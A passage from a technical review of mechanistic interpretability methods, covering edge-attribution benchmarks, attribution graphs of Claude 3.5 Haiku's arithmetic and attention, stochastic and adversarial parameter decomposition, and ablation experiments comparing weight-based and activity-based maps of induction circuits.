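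Training optimizes the mask values of all the edges together. For $\max(A, B)$, keeping both edges adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, while keeping one adds $\lambda$ and gives the same output, so training should keep only one. That edge then has a mask value of 1 and the other has 0, although the two are interchangeable. A mask value therefore doesn't measure an edge's effect, but researchers can measure how well the rounded circuit works as a whole. The method also needs a training run for every task, and Mueller and colleagues could not fit UGS into memory for their larger models.

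### How the methods compare

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests these methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a model $\mathcal{N}$, it defines faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge ablated. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD means that they do it about as well as the full model.

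The table shows CMD for four combinations of task and model. The last column shows how well each method ranks the true edges above the others in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. A perfect score in that column is 1.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
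|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average. Integrated gradients clearly helped on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but plain EAP did better on the difficult science questions.

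Patching each edge measures the exact effect that EAP only estimates, yet surprisingly it ranked the known circuit's edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands together, which the benchmark tests.

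CMD barely measures how well a method finds circuits small enough to read. It weights all circuit sizes equally, so half the weight goes to circuits with more than half the edges. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained every edge would score 0.75, about the same as scoring edges at random. A method could still get a good score, 0.014, if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, nearly five times as many as in ACDC's 68-edge circuit.

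*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning mask that started from EAP-IG scores. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 and left CMD at 0.03. A CPR above 1 is a poor sign if the aim is to describe the model, because it means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the model does, probably because they omit components such as the negative name movers. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts. Its CMD was 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 on simple multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.14.

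In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, a method they developed in parallel with another group, beat the other attribution methods on MIB. RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of output to input on that prompt. For $\min(1, a)$ at $a = 3$, the ratio is 1/3, so RelP estimates that setting $a$ to 0 changes the output by $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$, which is exact. Where the model multiplies two activations, RelP halves the gradient, because the full gradient would credit each factor with the whole product. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, RelP selected circuits of about 200 MLP neurons that were almost perfectly faithful.

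### Attribution graphs

All the circuits above apply to a task and need a metric, and most need corrupted prompts. Their usual nodes, heads and whole MLP layers, also reveal little about what passes along an edge. An attribution graph instead describes how a model produced one token on one prompt, with learned features as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a modified copy of the model, the local replacement model:

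1. They replace each MLP's output with the output of the cross-layer transcoders.
2. They add back the difference between the two outputs as a constant. These differences become error nodes.
3. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt.

The copy gives exactly the original output on this prompt. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature's input must pass, so that input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

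$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds the virtual weight, if both features are at the same token, to every route through attention heads. Suppose $s$ has activity 4, a head attends to its position with weight 0.5, and the head's OV matrix carries the write vector of $s$ onto the read vector of $t$ with strength 0.3. That route contributes $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ to the input of $t$. Without step 3, changing $s$ could also change the 0.5, and the contributions would no longer simply add up.

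Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes. The influence calculation ignores signs, so two large inputs that cancel each other both count as influential.

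### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They grouped the features by hand and found that the graph split into paths of different precision. In one, the last-digit path already visible in the virtual weights, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5. In another, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

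They then tested the paths in the real model by reversing the sign of a group's activity. Reversing the group for "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for the separation into paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

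Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed during the test, so suppressing a feature changes the next one by an amount that the weights already determine. The informative results are further downstream, such as the change from 95 to 98. Until someone runs such a test, the edges of an attribution graph are calculations about the modified copy, and Ameisen and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about the original.

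The hypotheses are generally fairly accurate over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

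### Explaining where the model attends

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves some of the most interesting steps out of an attribution graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but not why the model attended there, which is the key step in induction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same method and notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on attention patterns.

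Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of it. They write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of sparse autoencoder features. A head's attention score then splits into pairs, one feature $i$ at the query position and one feature $j$ at the key position:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

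Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of each edge passes through each attention head. On the "Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the name responded partly to a feature on the first "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When they scaled this feature down only where it entered the selected heads' attention scores, the model began to predict other aunts' names.

The method also showed, unexpectedly, that when Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they conflict. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first retrieves a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

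Pairs of query and key features explain a head's raw scores, but because of the softmax, a head may attend to one token because the others score low. Using autoencoders instead of transcoders also gives up linear edges through MLPs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match, instead of listing pairs of features. Retraining a model for sparse attention also simplifies its graphs. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution score, compared with more than forty in the model with ordinary attention.

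### Reconstruction error and single prompts

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. In Haiku, the largest set of transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In the smaller 18-layer model, where the error was 11.5%, the transcoders without the error correction matched the original model's top prediction on only half of a set of test prompts. The problem is worse on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source.

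Arora and colleagues avoid this error by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched groups of transcoder features from an earlier study of Haiku. Steering any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top prediction, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. The edges are still calculated from a linearized version of the model, which RelP constructs by its own rules. In the subject-verb tests, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

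Both kinds of graph normally include only components that are active on the prompt. In Haiku, features for familiar names switch off features for declining to answer. When the model does answer, the switched-off features are missing from the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

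A graph for one prompt also doesn't show whether the same path operates on another. Averages such as ERA extend the direct edges to many prompts, but not the edges through attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for attention heads with a tool for viewing what a head does across a wide range of text. Arora and colleagues tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. By scaling its activity, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is evidence that the neuron has a consistent effect, but not that the same edges lead to the neuron each time.

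## Splitting weight matrices into separately removable parts

A transcoder graph describes a second network that imitates the model, and a graph of heads or neurons uses whatever units the architecture happens to provide. Parameter decomposition takes its nodes from the model's own weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

and looks for parts such that only a few matter on any one input and the rest can be removed without changing the output. Each part has rank one. It takes the dot product of its input with a read direction $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. So the nodes come from the weights, as in a structural map, but researchers select and score them by removal, as in a causal map.

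SVD also splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but it can't produce more parts than the matrix's rank, and it doesn't account for what happens to a part's output later in the network. In the pentagon example of five features in two dimensions, $W$ has rank 2, so SVD gives two parts, each mixing several features. A more useful split has five parts, one for each column of $W$. If only the third feature is active, the other four columns multiply zeros, so removing them doesn't change $h = Wx$.

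### From attributions to random removal

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the memory. APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on an input and kept the top $k$, but nobody would know the right $k$ for a real model. Even in toy networks, APD found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings.

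In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one parts of single matrices and replaced the gradient estimates with random removal. They gave the method 20 parts for the pentagon network. Five came to match the columns of $W$ almost exactly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. When they inserted an identity matrix, which passes everything on unchanged, into the middle of the network, the method split it into two parts, as it should for a matrix of rank 2. APD failed on this modified network.

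A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 parts that acted as a single unit, whereas APD had found 100 separate parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that the newer answer is right, but it started with no expected answer to check against, so this is weaker evidence than the pentagon.

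### Causal importance and masks

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). At every token, each part has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the part would change the output, and a value of 0 means that one can remove it wholly or partly without consequence. The importance limits how far a mask $m_c$ can turn the part down:

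$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can lie anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0.3 can fall to 30% of its strength. Ideally, the model's output stays the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose part A raises a logit by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the weaker test would allow an importance of 0 for each. But removing only one of them shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

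A decomposition unrelated to the model could pass the weaker test. For example, each text in the training set could have its own part, built to give the right output on that text and marked as unimportant on all others. With all the other parts removed, every text would get the right output. This decomposition fails once the other texts' parts can stay partly on, because those parts interfere.

Checking every combination of masks is impossible, so VPD uses two kinds. Random masks draw each $r_c$ uniformly, while adversarial masks use an optimiser to adjust the $r_c$ so that the output moves as far as possible from the original. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on random masks alone produced decompositions that looked sound on average but failed completely under badly chosen masks. Adversarial masks also address the concern about Drori's sparse circuits that a search can pick removals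 whose errors happen to cancel.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, however. For example, a model might have 1,000 parts that it isn't using, half of which raise a logit by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. Random masks would typically shift the logit by about 0.1, but an adversary could raise it by 5 by removing only the parts that lower it. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call such parts unimportant, since their effects are superposition noise. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for all the texts in a batch, which stops it from exploiting the noise on one text. In training, they carry the adversarial masks over from batch to batch for a similar reason.

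The full training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under adversarial masks |
| Random reconstruction | the same divergence under random masks |
| Importance | the sum of $g_c^p$ over all parts, averaged over tokens |
| Frequency | parts that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | the squared difference between $W$ and the sum of its parts |

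The remainder term keeps the sum of the parts close to $W$. Any remainder becomes an extra part with its importance fixed at 0, so the sum is exact and the model must also work without that part. In the importance term, the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term gradually shifts from measuring the size of the important parts to counting them.

A single rank-one part can serve two unrelated computations, for instance one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Unlike the importance term, the frequency term favors separating them. It multiplies each $g_c^p$ by $\log_2(1 + n_c)$, where $n_c$ is the sum of the part's $g_c^p$ over the batch. A part that is fully important on 400 tokens receives a penalty of 400 × log₂ 401, or about 3,459, while two parts that are each fully important on 200 tokens receive a combined penalty of about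 3,060. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and say they have no principled measure of how simple a part is.

Measuring every $g_c$ directly would also take too many runs, so a separate network predicts them from the model's activations. It has eight layers and a width of 2,048, compared with four layers and a width of 768 for the model under study. Those dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model has. The parts are pieces of the model, but this much larger network predicts which of them are important at a given token.

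### How well the parts reproduce a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model trained on part of The Pile. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed for up to 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 of these on average.

The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every part on and only the remainders left out, and 2.84 under random masks. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. So the 205 parts lack much of what the model learned.

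The adversarial test shows a larger gap. The more steps the optimiser takes, the worse the masks it finds:

| Optimiser steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts clearly ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much a decomposition ought to have. They suggest it should be robust to the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing a model.

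Transcoders are a useful comparison, although they replace only MLP layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both on the final output, the best transcoders did better. Transcoders that received clean inputs from the original model raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. When errors from earlier layers fed into later layers, however, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 3, while VPD still raised it by no more than 0.42. These transcoders seem to have adapted to one testing arrangement instead of copying what each MLP does.

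VPD's units also split less than transcoder features do when capacity increases. In a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% when the number of available parts rose eightfold.

The decomposition does much less well on repeatability. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and matched each part to its nearest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole parts. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. The low similarity is a problem for anyone who wants to use the parts as the nodes of a map, because a second run would give a different set of nodes.

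### Attention spread over several heads

Query and key matrices cover all the heads in a layer, so a single part can extend over several of them. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the attention score of head $h$ splits into contributions from pairs of parts:

$$\text{score}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\left(u_c^{h\,T} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^{h}\right)(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over the query parts, $c'$ over the key parts, and $u^h$ is the portion of a write direction that belongs to head $h$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the positions. Rotary embeddings, which leave a model without a single QK matrix, therefore pose no special problem, because one can calculate the factor separately for each distance.

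*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this to the second layer, where one query part and one key part together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Both parts are important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part had little effect. A conventional map would label one of the layer's heads the previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the behaviour is tied more closely to the pair of parts than to any one head.

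Another query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It is strongly active on the verb in both "it is" and "she is", but it is usually important only in the first, because its effect depends on the presence of a key part that responds to words such as "it" or "there". A functional map would show the query part active in both phrases, but removing it would show that only the first depends on it.

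One objection to VPD is that it favours parts that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as any that drive deception, could be active on much of a model's text. The previous-token pair shows that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use. VPD would still have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

### Graphs of parts, with and without an adversary

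To trace a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues search for the smallest set of parts that preserves it and connect those parts with gradient-based attributions. They made two graphs for the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They made one using random and adversarial masks, and the other by switching off every part outside the chosen set.

| | With adversary | Without adversary |
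|---|---|---|
| Parts in the graph | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her", graph's parts only | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | 0.443 | under 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to read. Four parts carry something like "female" from "princess" to the position of "lost", and two detect a verb that a pronoun might follow. The graph also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does, which suggests the graph leaves out computations favouring other words.

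The adversary's result alone would not be conclusive, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise. A bracket-closing prompt provides better evidence. The model gives the right closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and removing a handful of attention output parts in the second layer cuts this to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues instead kept only the parts in their graph and left out the same attention parts, the probability stayed near 1, so anyone using that test would have concluded that they were unnecessary.

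They argue that the problem probably affects most methods that look for a subnetwork by masking, because few of them use an adversary. Learned masks over edges are an obvious example. The argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the failure only on their own parts in one small model, not on the heads and edges that other methods use. Their larger graphs are also incomplete, as the fall from 0.586 to 0.443 shows. The edges have the usual weaknesses of gradient estimates. The graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output, because an edge shows how strongly one part influenced another on that prompt, not the function that connects them.

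### Editing a part by hand

If a part does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues chose an MLP part that matters after the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

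Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They call their example cherry-picked because the model has several parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Manual editing might be useful where training examples are hard to get, but this experiment doesn't show that it would work for a behaviour whose parts are less specialised.

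### Describing single weights

Any learned decomposition raises the question of whether its parts reflect the model or the objective that produced them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid it with their rules for when a single weight matters. A language model proposes up to 100 rules for each weight, and each rule $f$ gets a score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\left(\text{recovery}(f),\ 1 - \text{recovery}(\text{not } f)\right)$$

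Recovery is the share of lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule in brackets applies. A rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of all tokens. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, restoring the weight only where the token is *import* or *from* recovered 100% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

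The success rates given earlier, repeated in the last column, come from the strictest of three checks:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

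Without a test on new text, the dense models would have looked far more interpretable than they are. In the sparse models, the rate was highest, at roughly a quarter, among the weights whose removal did the most damage.

Some of the rules are also more specific than a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for several of these weights distinguish between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would leave out.

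## Comparing the maps on the same network

Nearly every map so far comes from a different model, body of text or choice of nodes, and any of these could explain why two maps differ. A few studies have made two kinds of map of the same network to see how closely they match. Even accurate maps should not match perfectly. In the network of four parts, the large weight into an inactive unit, the correlation due to shared input and the ablation that had no effect were all accurate findings. A mismatch is a sign of error only when someone has used one kind of map to support a claim that needs another kind, for instance by calling a group of heads a circuit because they are active together.

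### Weights against activity

Li and colleagues built structural and functional maps for the heads of three models. For each pair of an earlier and a later head, they measured the total strength of the three routes in the weights and the partial correlation between the two heads' activity. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these two sets of values. They left out pairs of heads in the same layer because no weights connect them.

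In Llama-3.1-8B, the result was +0.173 for the first third of the layers, +0.104 for the middle third and +0.011 for the last. Li and colleagues suggest that activity follows the wiring more closely in early layers than in late ones. Pythia-160M fits this pattern, with a correlation of +0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. But the correlation is +0.20 in both the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, which has the same number and size of layers as Pythia-160M, so the decline with depth is not a general property of transformers.

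These correlations are all weak. The weights account for 3% of the variation in the functional map (the squared correlation) in Llama's early layers and 16% in Pythia's early layers, the strongest case. Across all pairs of heads, the correlation is +0.075 in Llama, −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia. The overall correlation can be near zero while correlations within individual thirds of the network are positive, because most pairs of heads are in different thirds. In a 12-layer model, only 18 of the 66 pairs of layers are in the same third.

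Much of this mismatch arises because the weights describe what one head could send another on any input, while the correlations come from one sample of text. The activity signal also leaves out the content of a head's output. But the positive correlations could be partly an artefact, because the weight scores here grow with the size of a head's weights and so might correlate with activity even if the heads' directions were not aligned. Normalised scores like Wang's would show whether the correlations reflect aligned directions or just weight size. Li and colleagues also give no chance level for these correlations.

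In Llama-3.1-8B's grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share key and value matrices, which allows a test with a known answer. Before collecting any data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would resemble one another in both maps. Two of their five tests, on incoming key and value connections, were almost certain to succeed because the heads share those matrices, but each head has its own query and output matrices, so the tests on activity could have failed. Between heads in the same layer, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. Using activity alone, the Louvain algorithm put 79.5% of an average group's heads in the same community, compared with 68.5% when the group labels were randomly shuffled within each layer.

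Here the weights do predict activity. Heads in a group mix the same value vectors, which probably gives their outputs large norms on the same tokens. This does not require a connection from one head to another.

For neurons, Wang checked the "wires" in GPT-2 small, the pairs with closely aligned write and read directions. On natural text, the median absolute correlation between two wired neurons was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. (This 0.31 is not comparable with the figures for heads. It measures how closely the activity of two neurons is related, whereas those figures measure how well the weights predict such relationships across all pairs.)

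So the wires do connect neurons that are active, but it is less certain that the signal passes along them. A neuron that reads from the direction another neuron writes to also picks up anything else written there, and other components may write there on the same tokens. Taking absolute values also hides whether the earlier neuron excites or suppresses the later one.

### Removing a community found in the weights

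Wang also tested the structural map by ablating the 30-head community in GPT-2 small that contains the five induction heads. To ablate a head, Wang replaced its attention-weighted values with their average. Each test prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so Wang measured induction by the drop in loss between the two, called the induction gain. In the intact model, the loss is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40.

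| Heads removed | Number | Induction gain lost | Median of five matched control sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

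Removing head 4.11 causes a loss of 1.9% and removing the other 24 heads causes a loss of 13.5%, but removing them all together causes a loss of 72.9%, as we would expect if they can compensate for each other. By contrast, the separate losses from removing the five induction heads and the remaining 25 heads add up to 133.7%, which is more than the total that could be lost. This is typical of successive steps in a chain, where breaking either step loses the same result. The earlier heads probably supply the previous-token signal that the induction heads need.

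A causal map made by removing one head at a time would wrongly give head 4.11 almost no importance. The weights reveal the error, because head 4.11 has the strongest K-composition with every induction head. The effects of single ablations can be an even worse guide for neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined 50 groups of 100 neurons. The effects of ablating the neurons one by one added up to a negative number in all 50 groups, but ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of them. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since the single-neuron scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100.

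The evidence that the map put the community's boundary in the right place is weaker. Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads, and did not ablate the other four communities. Ablating one of the control sets for the 24 other heads removed 36.1% of the gain, far more than ablating those heads did. Wang also did not ablate head 4.11 together with 24 random heads, which would have shown whether the map had grouped it with the right heads.

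The same experiment on five more models gave mixed results. A loss above 100% means the second block became harder to predict than the first.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Control, same layers | Control, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
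| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium is the clearest success, because removing the five induction heads alone makes almost no difference, while removing the community accounts for nearly all of the effect. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because removing random heads does almost as much damage, and Wang reports it only as a caveat. In GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B, the communities are too big to narrow down the computation's location much. Removing the GPT-2 large community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in many layers, so the same-layer control had to include 222 of the community's own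 heads.

Wang tested neurons in a similar way, ranking them by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 reduced the induction gain by under 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. In Pythia-160M, removing the top 1,000 reduced the gain by 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. Any small set of neurons seems to contribute little to the induction heads, as expected from the weights, but this does not seem true of all the neurons together.

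### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Wang then looked for directions that the model as a whole relies on for induction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, one can add up its squared coupling with every matrix $X$ that reads from the stream or writes to it:

$$\sum_X \frac{\|X^T v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The sum covers the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, plus the network's embedding and output matrices. Wang took the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals and kept the two most strongly coupled to position relative to token identity, since induction depends on where a token last occurred. The deletion replaces the stream $x$ with $x - VV^T x$ before every layer and before the output, where the columns of $V$ are these two directions.

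The next table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the stream's activity varies most on ordinary text. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain lost, then the rise in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

| Model | Directions chosen from weights | Directions chosen from activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, 1.6 | 87.4%, 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, 3.4 | 88.5%, 7.7 |
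| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, 1.3 | 86.6%, 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, 8.1 | 42.0%, 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, 9.7 | 78.0%, 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, 8.6 | 84.5%, 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions reduced the gain by at most 3.0% in the models in the table, but by 60–98% in GPT-Neo, which the table omits. A direction can also be necessary for induction because it is necessary for almost everything. In the Pythia models, deleting the tested directions severely damages prediction in general. Guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 9.7 nats leaves Pythia-2.8B worse than guessing if its normal loss is above 1.1.

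The effects in GPT-2 are more selective. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the second block rose from 0.25 to 11.89, while the loss on the first block barely changed. Removing the directions chosen from activity raised the loss on ordinary text two to four times as much for a similar loss of induction. Even so, removing the 30-head community from GPT-2 small impaired induction slightly more and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, so it is the more precise intervention.

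The Pythia models use rotary embeddings, so their weights contain no matrix of positions from which to choose directions. Wang instead estimated one from average activations on random tokens. The choice of directions matters. In Pythia-160M, taking the two with the highest totals, regardless of position, reduced the gain by only 46%.

### Image networks clustered both ways

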